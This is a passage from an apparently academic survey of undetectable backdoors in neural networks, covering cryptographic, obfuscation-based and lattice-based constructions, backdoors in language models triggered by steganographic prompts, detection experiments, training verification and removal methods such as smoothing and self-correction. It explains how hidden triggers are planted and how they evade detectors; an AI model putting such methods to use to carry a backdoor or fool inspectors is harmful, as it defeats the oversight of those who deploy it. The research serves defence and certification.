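The lattice-based random Fourier construction has a similar weakness. Goldwasser and colleagues had not analysed what an attacker could do without the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, measure a backdoor's strength by comparing the key holder with the best efficient attacker who does not have the key. A strength above 1 means that the key holder can produce better adversarial examples. They report that this construction's strength is below 1, so an efficient attacker without the key can do better than the key holder. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

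Collins and colleagues' experiment suggests why. When they added a random wrong key to the inputs, about 49% of the answers changed. An attacker who can query the classifier would probably need only a few random shifts to change the answer on a given input. Much shorter shifts may work too. The real key had a length of about 6.3, but a random shift of length 1/2 changes each cosine's phase by a random amount, typically half a turn, which can be enough to scramble the total.

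The backdoor remains undetectable, but the key is mainly a convenience, giving Snoogle a single shift that works on nearly every input without any queries. The backdoor's advantage over natural adversarial examples seems smaller than Goldwasser and colleagues had argued. They put the change a backdoor needs at roughly d^ε for a small ε, compared with √d for natural adversarial examples in d dimensions. But the √d figure comes from geometric arguments about classifiers in general, and classifiers built on random Fourier features seem to have adversarial examples much closer than that.

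The signature construction avoids this problem if the original classifier is robust. Without the signing key, an attacker then has no feasible way to find any adversarial example.

Both white-box constructions are also limited to networks with one hidden layer, whose random incoming weights stay fixed during training. In ordinary deep networks, the weights start out random, but training adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor could survive this training.

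### What a test of the finished model can certify

Suppose an ideal version of Train always returns a perfectly robust classifier, and someone finds an undetectable backdoor for it. Backdoor then returns classifiers that have an adversarial example near every input, but no efficient test can tell them from the robust ones. Both kinds must therefore pass any efficient certification test at nearly the same rate, so if 99% of the robust classifiers pass, about 99% of the backdoored ones do too.

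The signature construction can add a backdoor to a model produced by any training algorithm, present or future, and provably no efficient test that relies on queries can detect it. Robustness measurements based on attacks also miss the backdoor, even when the attacks use the weights, because no efficient search finds an input on which the original model h and the backdoored model h̃ differ. For instance, if someone added a signature backdoor to the most robust CIFAR-10 model, its accuracy under AutoAttack would stay the same, but the key holder could change its answer on any photograph by altering some colour values by 1.

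The conclusion is less firm for tests that analyse the weights in other ways. An inspector may notice a signature check. Inspection does not reveal the random-feature backdoors, but the honest classifiers they imitate are not robust. If an efficient attack can find adversarial examples in the backdoored classifier without the key, it must work about equally well on the honest one, because otherwise it could be used to tell the two apart. The 2022 constructions therefore do not include a robust training method with a white-box undetectable backdoor.

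For some training methods, no such backdoor can exist. If a trainer keeps a network's weights small enough, a simple calculation proves that its Lipschitz constant, the model's steepest slope, is low. Any inspector can repeat the calculation and confirm that small changes to an input cannot alter a confident answer, whoever trained the network. A backdoor that worked within the certified distance would make this calculation fail. The argument of Goldwasser and colleagues rules out a general test that works on any model a trainer delivers, but it does not rule out designing models to be easy to certify, or making a model safe without finding its backdoor, for example by averaging its answers over noisy copies of the input.

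### Certifying the training instead

Snoogle's power comes from controlling the weights or the random numbers, so an attacker who can only tamper with training data is weaker. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who plant a secret rule for what counts as a trigger, but only through the labels of training examples. If training plants the rule successfully, it is also an efficient way to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. An attacker therefore cannot feasibly use this method to plant a rule that is infeasible to learn.

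Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Attacker and defender both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the input, but both did no better than chance when recovering the secret required solving a problem related to learning with errors. The result depends on the defender having labelled examples of triggers, which may be difficult to obtain in practice, and it does not show how to detect whether a model has a backdoor.

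A bank that cannot certify Snoogle's classifier may still be able to certify how Snoogle trained it. Cryptographic methods let one computer prove to another that it ran a given program correctly, and checking the proof takes much less work than running the program. Requiring such a proof would stop the signature backdoor, because the agreed training algorithm would not have produced a signature check. It would not by itself stop the random-feature backdoor, because Snoogle did run the agreed algorithm. The bank would also need to certify the random numbers, which it could not do by testing them, because Snoogle's numbers pass every efficient test.

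Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the bank could supply the random numbers itself, or that Snoogle could prove it sampled them correctly. A group of servers could also generate them with a coin-flipping protocol, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest. Producing the proof takes Snoogle considerably more work than the training. A more serious drawback is that the bank must know which algorithm Snoogle should run. If the bank hired Snoogle for its expertise, there may be no agreed algorithm to check.

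Methods that need less computation provide less certainty. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method in which the trainer hands over its data, its code and the versions of the model saved during training. The verifier retrains a few segments and checks whether each saved version shows signs of having memorised the data it was supposedly just trained on. This can take as little as 1.3% of the computation used for the original training.

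The trainer must also commit to a random seed in a way that the verifier can check. Choi and colleagues require this because statistical checks on the starting weights are too loose to stop a trainer from choosing convenient ones. The random-feature backdoor is a stronger reason, since it shows that some dishonest choices would pass any efficient check. Choi and colleagues do not prove that their method is secure, and they expect it to miss changes that affect only a few training examples.

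In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a compact fingerprint of the weights at every training step and replay randomly chosen steps to check them. On a language model with 2 billion parameters, this increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Full cryptographic proofs of training are still much slower. One system they cite takes up to a second per update for a network of only 10 million parameters.

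Their faster method depends on a program that runs on the trainer's own computer, and they assume that the trainer cannot tamper with it. They also assume that the verifier has the model's complete initial state. If Snoogle generated that state, having it would not protect a bank from the random-feature backdoor, because the backdoor could already be in the initial weights. Someone the bank trusts must draw the random numbers for those weights.

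## Undetectable backdoors in deep networks

Researchers have since tried to extend Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box backdoors from networks with one hidden layer to deep ones. Some scramble the whole network cryptographically, some plant the backdoor in a random first layer, and others alter the last layers of ordinary trained classifiers.

### Hiding the signature check by obfuscation

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) use indistinguishability obfuscation to hide the check that reveals the signature backdoor. This technique rewrites programs so that if two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell their rewritten forms apart.

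Obfuscation works on circuits of logic gates, so the trainer converts the finished network into a circuit, obfuscates it, and converts the result back into a network. The conversion rounds each input to a fixed number of bits. If the network's Lipschitz constant is 4 and each coordinate keeps 16 bits, rounding changes the output by at most 4/2¹⁶, or about 0.00006. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that honest trainers follow the same steps to protect trade secrets or private training data. A dishonest trainer adds the backdoor to the circuit just before obfuscating it.

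A backdoored circuit sometimes gives a different output from the honest one, so the definition of obfuscation alone doesn't guarantee that the two look alike. Kalavasis and colleagues solve this problem with a pseudorandom generator, for example one that stretches 128 bits to 256. The dishonest trainer picks a secret seed and writes the generator's output for that seed into the circuit. The circuit switches to the trainer's chosen answer whenever the lowest bits of an input contain a seed that produces this output.

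Suppose the trainer had written in 256 random bits instead. The generator has at most 2¹²⁸ outputs, so the random bits are almost certainly not one of them, and no input can trigger the switch. This circuit then always gives the same output as the honest one, which the trainer pads to the same size, so no efficient test can tell the two apart after obfuscation. No efficient test can tell the random bits from a real output of the generator either. Therefore, no efficient test can tell the backdoored network from an honest one, even with access to all the weights.

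Anyone who saw one input that activates the backdoor could copy the seed from it. The circuit therefore also requires a valid signature on the rest of the input, which makes the backdoor non-replicable. The construction works with any training method, as long as obfuscation follows training.

The same approach extends to language models, but a prompt has no low-order bits in which to hide a seed, so Kalavasis and colleagues assume that the attacker has a steganographic function, which hides a string of bits in a text without changing its apparent meaning. In their example, a correctly spelled word stands for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. At one bit per word, a 128-bit seed would take at least 128 words, about half of them misspelled, which a reader would almost certainly notice. When a prompt contains the right seed, a second, malicious language model inside the same circuit takes over.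 This version has no signature check, and they leave open how to make it non-replicable.

In the same year, Andis Draguns and colleagues built backdoored language models without obfuscation by compiling cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) write in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that no efficient attacker can find the trigger for these models, even with access to the weights, but that the backdoor is not fully white-box undetectable.

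Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical". Cryptographers have shown how to build indistinguishability obfuscation from well-studied assumptions, but Bogdanov and colleagues note that it is still far too slow for practical use. They also object that even the honest models in this theorem must contain obfuscated circuits. The theorem shows that an obfuscated network with a backdoor looks like an obfuscated network without one, but neither looks like a network straight from training. If honest suppliers don't sell obfuscated networks, a bank could refuse to buy any without turning away an honest supplier.

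### A backdoor in a random first layer

Bogdanov and colleagues' construction of July 2026 doesn't need obfuscation. It works for deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of random Gaussian numbers, which training never changes, and has far fewer outputs than inputs.
- The later layers are well-conditioned, which means that they never stretch some distances much more than others.
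- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

This backdoor makes the model give nearly the same output for two inputs that are far apart, whereas the backdoors described so far make a model give different answers to two nearly identical inputs. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that such pairs could cause missed detections or false alarms in sensitive systems. But the key holder cannot do this for an arbitrary pair, because the two inputs always differ by a multiple of one secret vector.

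To plant the backdoor, the trainer picks a secret vector z whose coordinates are all 1 or −1. The trainer then draws each row of the first layer's matrix A from the usual Gaussian distribution, on the condition that the row's product with z is almost zero. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, adding z to any input x hardly changes the first layer's output, and so hardly changes the final output.

If inputs could be any real numbers, anyone could do this, because when A has 100 rows and 10,000 columns, ordinary linear algebra finds many vectors that A sends exactly to zero. But if the coordinates must be small whole numbers, finding a vector that A sends even close to zero is as hard as certain worst-case lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve. The condition on the later layers ensures that two inputs with nearly equal final outputs also had nearly equal first-layer outputs.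 Anyone who found such a pair without the key would therefore have solved the lattice problem.

### Counting the solutions

Bogdanov and colleagues must also show that a matrix built around a secret vector z looks like one drawn honestly. This is possible because honestly drawn matrices have such vectors too. Suppose the first layer has 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, and the trainer requires each row's product with z to be so small that a random row would meet the requirement with probability 2⁻⁹⁹. All 100 rows of a random matrix would then meet it with probability 2⁻⁹⁹⁰⁰. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible vectors z, so an honestly drawn matrix has 2¹⁰⁰ solutions on average, although no efficient algorithm can find one.

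The trainer's procedure still doesn't draw every matrix as often as an honest trainer would. A matrix with twice as many solutions is twice as likely to come up, because any of its solutions could have been the secret vector. The backdoor would be undetectable if every matrix had the same number of solutions. But if half of all matrices had 10% fewer solutions than average and the other half had 10% more, the procedure would produce the second kind 55% of the time instead of 50%. Someone able to count the solutions would then have an advantage of 0.05 in detecting the backdoor.

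In ordinary lattice cryptography, modular arithmetic keeps the number of solutions nearly constant. A neural network uses real numbers, and similar inputs have similar outputs, so a vector is more likely to be a solution if a similar vector is one. Bogdanov and colleagues had to show that this makes the count vary only a little. They compare the average of the squared count with the square of the average count, which comes down to how often two vectors are both solutions. If the cosine of the angle between the vectors is ρ, this happens more often than it would by independent chance, by a factor of at most

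(1 − ρ²)^(−m/2)

For two random vectors of 10,000 signs, ρ is typically about 0.01, and the factor is about 1.005. The factor is much larger for very similar vectors, but such pairs are so rare that they contribute almost nothing.

The result bounds the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, which is the largest advantage any test can have in telling them apart, however much computation it uses. Up to a logarithmic factor, this distance is of order √(m/n), which is 0.1 in the example. Bogdanov and colleagues call such a backdoor statistically undetectable.

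They also prove that the bound is nearly the best possible, using a test that anyone can run. A row of a backdoored matrix has almost no component in the direction of z, so its squared entries add up to about 9,999 on average instead of 10,000. For all 100 rows, the average total falls from 1,000,000 to about 999,900, a tiny difference compared with the total's standard deviation of about 1,400. Someone who used the total to sort an equal mix of honest and backdoored models would be right about 51% of the time.

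The guarantee covers inspectors with unlimited computing power, but it is weaker than the usual cryptographic standard because the inspector's advantage is not negligible. It shrinks only as 1/√n when m is fixed. Evidence can also accumulate across models. If someone collected 2,000 models from the same dishonest trainer, each with its own secret vector, the sum of all their totals would be about three standard deviations too low.

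### How strong the backdoor is

For this kind of backdoor, Bogdanov and colleagues' measure of strength is a ratio:

strength = (smallest output distance an efficient attacker can reach without the key) / (largest output distance the key holder ever gets)

Both distances are between the model's outputs on two different inputs. Under the lattice assumption, the strength is at least of order

2^(n/m) / (β√(nm))

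ignoring logarithmic factors. If the later layers are scaled so that they never shrink a distance, β is their Lipschitz constant. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the bound is 2¹⁰⁰/1,000 divided by β, or about 10²⁷/β.

The guaranteed strength can fall sharply with depth. The construction allows leaky ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and usually multiply negative ones by 0.01, so each layer can increase β by a factor of 100. In a network with ten layers, the guaranteed strength falls to about 10⁷, and with fourteen layers the guarantee disappears. The theorem also assumes that the computer stores the weights very precisely. With standard 32-bit numbers, rounding alone would make the first layer's two outputs differ by about a millionth in each coordinate. The key holder would still have a large advantage over everyone else, but it would be far smaller than 10²⁷.

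Bogdanov and colleagues also tested how well existing algorithms perform without the key, using single matrices with 100 columns and 10 to 30 rows. The secret vector gave an output of length about 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search methods only got the length down to between 0.03 and 0.13. The lattice method LLL can recover a secret vector if the trainer makes Az too small, but the researchers could test this only on matrices with up to 50 columns, and they expect rounding errors to make LLL fail on larger ones.

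These experiments went beyond what the theorem covers. A matrix of that size without a backdoor would almost never have a vector with so small an output, so an inspector with unlimited time could detect the backdoor by searching for such a vector. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test could detect it, but they have not proved this.

The researchers also trained a deep network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. Its frozen first layer turned 784 pixels into 256 numbers. The network produced embeddings, lists of numbers that describe a picture. A classifier with ten outputs would have needed a later layer that compresses its input, which would break the second condition. A linear classifier that used the embeddings was right about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. Its accuracy fell to 86.5%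 when the researchers reduced the contrast to make room for the backdoor pattern. They then added a multiple of the secret vector to a picture of an ankle boot. The altered picture's embedding was much closer to the original's than the embedding of another ankle boot was.

The demonstration shows that the backdoor works in a trained network, but the theorem guarantees almost nothing at this size. The distance √(m/n) is about 0.57, and 2^(n/m) is about 8, far below √(nm), which is about 450. Bogdanov and colleagues left the exact distance for future work.

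### Ordinary image classifiers

Most image classifiers don't meet the first two conditions, because training changes every layer and the later layers compress their inputs. Two papers from May 2026 describe ways to plant backdoors in such classifiers by altering the final layers of a trained network.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* adapts Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoor based on sparse PCA. The attacker adds random noise to some weights in the final layers, plus a signal along a secret direction with few nonzero coordinates. The attacker also computes a trigger, a single pattern that works on most images and changes each colour value by at most 24 on a 0 to 255 scale. The researchers tested a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, SVHN and the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB. The table gives each network's accuracy before and after the attack,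 then the trigger's success rate.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 80.2% → 74.1%; 99.5% | 91.1% → 85.2%; 75.5% | 88.7% → 80.8%; 75.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 86.8% → 78.3%; 93.5% | 94.3% → 85.2%; 80.4% | 94.4% → 87.4%; 60.8% |
| Vision transformer | 97.5% → 97.3%; 99.6% | 96.9% → 95.5%; 95.5% | 98.0% → 97.6%; 70.8% |

The researchers prove undetectability relative to an unusual kind of honest network, one with the added noise but no secret direction. If sparse PCA is hard, any efficient test's advantage in telling the backdoored network from this reference network shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider. The researchers also prove that the noise leaves nearly all of the original network's answers unchanged if the noise is small enough and the original is confident about most inputs. They conclude that a sound detector has to accept the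 reference network and therefore cannot reliably reject the backdoored one.

Their measurements show that the guarantee does not yet apply to the smaller networks they tested. The reference networks were within 0.2 percentage points of the originals' accuracy, while the backdoored convolutional networks and ResNets lost 6 to 9 points. Anyone who knows how accurate the clean network should be could usually detect the backdoored one by running both on test images. Only the backdoored vision transformers lost so little accuracy, at most 1.4 points, that they would be hard to detect this way.

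Eggen and colleagues, who wrote the other paper, object that training would not naturally produce the reference network. The proof's defenders can reply that the reference has no backdoor, so rejecting it is a false alarm. But if honest suppliers never add such noise to their weights, a buyer can accept that false alarm, just as a bank can reject obfuscated networks.

The proof covers all efficient tests, but the experiments used only three published detectors. One of them, Neural Cleanse, looks for a class into which an unusually small change can push any image. The three detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 means guessing. Each setting had only ten backdoored and ten reference networks, so part of this advantage may be chance, but one detector, UNICORN, reached 0.5 in two settings. The researchers also tested the backdoors after training the final layers further on a few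 hundred clean images. On CIFAR-10, the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time in two of the three networks, but on SVHN its success rate in ResNet-18 fell from 80% to 3%.

Eggen and colleagues start from a direction that the network has already learned. To make the network classify ships as trucks, they find the direction that best separates its internal representations of the two classes. They keep the direction's largest coordinates, strengthen the final weights along it, and compute a trigger that pushes pictures of ships in that direction. They tested ResNet18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and on three collections of medical images, showing blood cells, skin lesions and tissue.

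With the trigger added, the backdoored ResNet18 classified ships as trucks 93% of the time, compared with 33% for the clean network. But the vision transformer classified cars as trucks 95% of the time with the backdoor and 91% without it, so the backdoor added little to an ordinary adversarial attack. Accuracy fell by up to 9 points in ResNet18 and by at most 3 in the transformer.

Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all 16 combinations of network and classes. Eggen and colleagues also tried removing inactive weights, clipping extreme weights and adding noise, letting each defence reduce the network's accuracy by at most 5%. The trigger usually still worked more than half the time, although clipping reduced its success rate from 88% to 35% in one case. Five epochs of further training did not remove the backdoor, but Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that enough further training always would.

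They conjecture, but do not prove, that their backdoor is white-box undetectable. The proof for sparse PCA requires a random secret direction and weights with a known distribution. Their construction meets neither condition, because an inspector could estimate the direction and nobody has a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed. They argue that trained networks already contain many strong directions, so one more would not stand out, and they assume that the inspector has no clean network for comparison. Nobody has yet proved that a backdoor in a network straight from ordinary training can be hidden from someone who has the weights.

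### Proving who trained a model

Bogdanov and colleagues point out that an honest company can also use the trainer's secret, the vector z, to prove a model's origin. Once the company reveals z, anyone can run the model on z and on the all-zero vector and check that the outputs are nearly equal. No efficient algorithm could have found z from the finished model, so it must have come from whoever sampled the first layer.

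Once the trainer reveals z, anyone who has seen it can make the same claim. A company that wants to prove ownership more than once could instead give a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the checker that the company knows z without revealing it. Such proofs are usually slow, but Bogdanov and colleagues expect them to be practical here because the check is simple.

The theorem applies to the model as the trainer delivered it, but a thief could change the first layer. In the example with 10,000 inputs, adding random noise of about 0.01 to every first-layer weight would change each coordinate of Az by about 1. An outsider can get coordinates of that size by choosing a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so z would no longer prove anything. The model would probably work almost as well as before, because the noise is small compared with the weights, which have a typical size of 1.

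Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, use the signature backdoor to trace copies of a network. The owner runs a signature check alongside the network and gives an auditor a set of signed test images with deliberately wrong labels. The model gives those labels only when it receives a valid signature, so an auditor who gets them from a suspected copy has strong evidence that it came from the owner's model. Like the original signature backdoor, this mark survives further training.

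A model's owner can use the same check to control access by giving false answers to users without a valid signature. The owner can also give each customer a different signature and a matching set of test images. If a customer leaks the model with their signature, the owner can identify them by checking which set of images the leaked copy labels correctly.

Ngo and colleagues prove their protocols secure only against people who can query the model but cannot see inside it. Someone with the full model could find the signature check and delete it. A rival could also train a new model on the protected model's answers, and the mark would not carry over. Ngo and colleagues suggest making such copying harder by limiting queries or requiring users to authenticate.

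## Removing a backdoor without finding it

A bank that cannot tell whether Snoogle's classifier has a backdoor may still be able to use it safely. The bank could run every classifier it buys through a cleaning procedure and use only the result. The computer scientist Or Zamir, who helped construct the first undetectable backdoors, compared this to washing hands, since soap removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

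### Averaging over noise

Goldwasser and colleagues proposed one such procedure, called smoothing, in their 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors. Suppose the classifier h gives each loan application x a score between −1 and 1, and the sign of the score decides the outcome. The bank replaces this score with an average over noisy copies of the application:

h̃(x) = average of h(x + t)

where t is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. A sample of 1,000 noisy copies gives this average to within 0.1 with a probability of nearly 99%, however many coordinates there are.

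Moving x by a distance r changes the average by at most about 3.8r/σ. This holds for any h, however Snoogle built it, because two applications close together compared with σ produce nearly the same noisy copies. If σ is 10, an applicant with an average score of −1 must move the application by at least 2.6 to raise that average to zero.

The averaged classifier must also remain accurate. To prove that it does, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that inputs are spread evenly over some region and that the true score changes slowly. If the true score's steepest slope is L, smoothing adds at most 2Lσ√d to the average error in d dimensions. This bound can be large when d is large. With 10,000 coordinates and σ = 10, a noisy copy is typically 1,000 units from the original, while the guarantee covers changes of only a few units. The true score must therefore be almost constant over distances far greater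 than the changes the bank wants to resist. The bank can measure the averaged classifier's accuracy on past applications. The limit on how fast the average can change holds even if that accuracy is poor.

Smoothing easily disables the simplest signature backdoor, because the noise scrambles the low-order bits that hold the signature. But Snoogle can protect the signature with an error-correcting code and make larger changes to the application, so that it survives the noise. The bank can respond by adding more noise, but too much makes the classifier useless. The defence therefore works only if the bank knows how large the backdoor's changes can be and the classifier remains useful with σ well above that size.

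Smoothing fails against a different kind of backdoor, which requires no change to the input. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a tax authority that buys a model to pick out suspicious returns. The supplier keeps a secret list of favoured people, whose returns the model always clears. If the supplier also makes the model clear every input near a favoured person's return, the model gives the wrong answer on all the noisy copies, and their average is wrong too. In a high-dimensional space, such a neighbourhood contains almost none of the returns people actually file, so the model's measured accuracy hardly changes.

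### Program self-correction

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues query the model at points spread over the whole distribution instead of near the input. They build on program self-correction, an idea from the 1980s.

Suppose a program P adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, but gives wrong answers on 15% of its inputs, scattered at random. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and runs the program three times:

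C(x, +, y) = P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u))

For example, 62 + 75 is 37 modulo 100. If u is 41, the three calls should give 62 + 41 = 3, then 75 − 41 = 34, and finally 3 + 34 = 37. Each call is right with probability about 0.85, so all three are right with probability about 0.85³, or 0.61.

This is worse than the original program's 85% accuracy. But if P gets 62 + 75 wrong, repeating the call doesn't help, whereas each run of C uses a new u and may give the right answer. The user can therefore run C many times and take the majority answer, without finding out which inputs P gets wrong. With 101 runs, the majority answer is wrong only about 1% of the time, and with 1,001 runs, the error is below one in 100 billion.

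The example depends on the errors being scattered. A dishonest programmer could put them all in sums that begin with 62, so the first call would fail for every u. The method can withstand deliberate errors only if each query by itself looks like a random ordinary input, whatever input the user started from. The programmer then cannot make many queries fail without also making the program inaccurate on ordinary inputs, and the user can measure that inaccuracy.

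### A definition of safe removal

Many different models may be accurate enough for a given task. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues count any malicious choice among them as a backdoor. Their definition covers models that favour people on a list as well as models with secret triggers.

Their defender is an algorithm called a mitigator. It can query the delivered model f and draw labelled examples from the true distribution D. For each D in some family, there must be an ideal distribution of clean models that does not depend on f. The mitigator is secure if, for every f with error at most ε₀, its output g meets two conditions:

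- The distribution of g is within a negligible distance of the ideal one.
- The error of g is at most ε₁, except with negligible probability.

The strongest version measures the distance by total variation, so no test can distinguish g from a clean model with more than a negligible advantage. If the bank applies such a mitigator, it gets practically the same classifier whether or not the supplier was honest. That classifier may still reject some good applicants, but Snoogle cannot influence which ones.

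A global mitigator outputs a whole clean model. A local mitigator takes one input and outputs only the answer for that input, which can take far fewer resources. Either kind is useful only if it requires fewer resources than training a new model, since a bank with enough data and computing power could discard Snoogle's model and train its own.

### Recovering a rule from its parities

The global mitigator works on uniformly random strings of bits, written as 1 and −1. Every function of such a string is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the bits. For instance, the majority of three bits is

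½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

A function is Fourier-heavy if none of its nonzero weights is too small. Here they all have size 1/2.

Suppose the true labels follow this rule on all but at most 0.17% of strings, and Snoogle's classifier is wrong on at most 0.17%. Each weight in the classifier is then within 1/6 of the corresponding weight in the rule, wherever Snoogle put the errors. The rule's four parities therefore have weights of at least 1/3 in the classifier, and all other parities have weights of at most 1/6. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds parities with large weights by querying a function, can use this gap to pick out exactly those four.

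The mitigator then discards Snoogle's classifier and estimates the four weights from new labelled examples. Snoogle could influence only the list of parities, but every sufficiently accurate classifier gives the same list.

This can save a lot of computation. Decision trees of depth log n are Fourier-heavy, but a known algorithm for learning them from random examples takes about n^(log n) steps, or about 10³⁰ for strings of 1,024 bits. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn them from random examples. The mitigator takes polynomial time because querying Snoogle's classifier gives it information that random examples do not. But the smallest weights in such a tree can be tiny, so the theorem requires a very accurate classifier. For strings of 1,024 bits, the classifier can be wrong on at most about one in 38 million.

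### Drawing a line through the input

The local mitigators apply to models that predict a number, when the true answer is close to a linear function or a polynomial and the inputs are spread evenly over a bounded convex region. To find the answer at an input x\*, the linear version picks a random point x in the region and draws a line from x\* through x. It picks another point x′ on that line, queries the model at x and x′, and extrapolates linearly from the two answers to x\*. It repeats this with new points and takes the median of the results.

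The mitigator chooses x′ so that, considered by itself, it is also uniformly distributed over the region. So if Snoogle's model is badly wrong on 1% of the region, at least 98% of the pairs avoid the bad part, even if the bad part includes the whole neighbourhood of x\*. The remaining pairs have little effect on the median.

Picking x′ evenly along the line would put it near the centre far too often, and Snoogle could put the errors there. In a ball with 100 dimensions, for example, more than 99% of the volume lies in the outer 5% of the radius. Points with the right distribution avoid this problem, but they tend to be close together and far from x\*, which magnifies small errors. Suppose x\* is the centre of a ball of radius 1, and the two points are at distances 0.97 and 0.99 from it. If the model's answers there are off by 0.001 in opposite directions, the slope is off by 0.1, and the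 estimate at the centre is off by about 0.1. In n dimensions, errors grow by a factor of order n.

The number of queries does not depend on n, and the mitigator needs no labelled examples, whereas fitting a new linear function takes on the order of n examples. Snoogle can still decide where the final answer falls within the margin of error. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, another version removes this influence on average. It compares the model's answers with some true labels, estimates the bias that Snoogle introduced and subtracts it. It also magnifies errors by a factor of about n^0.9, slightly less than the first version does.

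For polynomials of degree k, the mitigator queries k + 1 points on a line and fits a polynomial through the answers. Errors may grow by a factor of order (nk²)^k, which is about 700 million for n = 100 and k = 3, before including the constant factor.

Some growth of this kind is unavoidable if the answer must be close to the true polynomial. In a ball of radius 1 with 10,000 dimensions, the polynomial (1 − |x|²)² equals 1 at the centre, but it is below 0.0001 at all but a fraction e⁻⁵⁰ of points because almost all of the volume is near the surface. Snoogle could deliver a model that always answers 0, and random queries would not reveal that the answer at the centre should be 1.

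### How far this is from photographs

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues make no assumptions about how Snoogle built the model, and the bank can check its accuracy with labelled examples. But they must assume something about the true labels. If each label were an independent coin flip, the labels of other inputs would give no information about the label of x\*, and querying a model would be no better than collecting examples. The researchers also show that no mitigator can beat ordinary learning for every distribution of inputs.

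Their theorems require evenly spread inputs and a simple algebraic rule, and photographs and sentences meet neither condition. Natural photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and whether a picture shows a horse is not a low-degree polynomial in its pixels. Applying self-correction to photographs would require a way to work out one photograph's label from the labels of other, randomly chosen ones. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work in practice, and they name finding broader families of suitable distributions as a central direction for future work.

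### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked instead whether a defender can recognise a trigger when it arrives. They worked at the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep advanced AI systems from acting against people's intentions. Their game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from a known class.
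2. Chance draws a trigger x\* from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f\* from the class that differs from f at x\*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, each with probability 1/2, and must say which.

The defender can read the function's full description. The order of the first two steps matters. Suppose each function in the class gives 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew x\* in advance could choose an f that gives 1 at x\* and an f\* that gives 1 at some other random input. Whether the defender received f or f\*, it would almost always see a function that gives 1 somewhere other than the input it had to check, so it could only guess.

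With unlimited computing power, the defender can use the suspect function's answers on other inputs to predict its answer on the given one. Suppose the class has VC dimension 10 and ε is 1/100,000. The defender labels about 20,000 random inputs with the suspect function, predicts the answer on the given input from those labels, and repeats this with many new samples. The probability that the attacker has changed any label in a given sample is at most 1/5. If no label was changed, the prediction is wrong with an average probability of at most 1/2,000. The defender declares a backdoor if most of the predictions differ from the suspect function's answer on the given input. This strategy wins more than 99.8% of games.

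For a class with VC dimension v, the best defender loses with probability of order vε, capped at 1/2. No defender can do much better because there are v inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If the attacker uses only these inputs and changes the label of one, the new labelling is as plausible as the old. VC dimension also determines how many examples ordinary learning needs, so Christiano and colleagues conclude that without computational limits, defence is exactly as hard as learning.

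### When the defender has limited time

If an efficient algorithm can learn a class, the same voting strategy gives an efficient defence. Christiano and colleagues use a class of random functions to prove that efficient defence is also possible without efficient learning. Any two of these functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no suitable f\* to choose. However, no efficient learner can predict the functions' values.

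Decision trees are a more natural example of defence taking less computation than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random strings, the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and ε is 2⁻⁶⁰. The defender follows the given input through the tree and declares a backdoor if it reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more. A random input reaches such a leaf with probability at most 1,000 × 2⁻³⁰, about one in a million.

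To see why this catches the trigger, suppose x\* reaches depth a in f and depth b in f\*. Every string that agrees with x\* on the bits checked along both paths reaches the same two leaves, so f and f\* disagree on all of these strings. They make up at least a fraction 2^(−a−b) of all inputs, and this fraction can be at most 2⁻⁶⁰, so at least one of the depths is 30 or more. The attacker had to choose f before x\* was drawn at random, so a is almost certainly below 30, which means b is at least 30. The defender needs no examples and only one pass through the tree.

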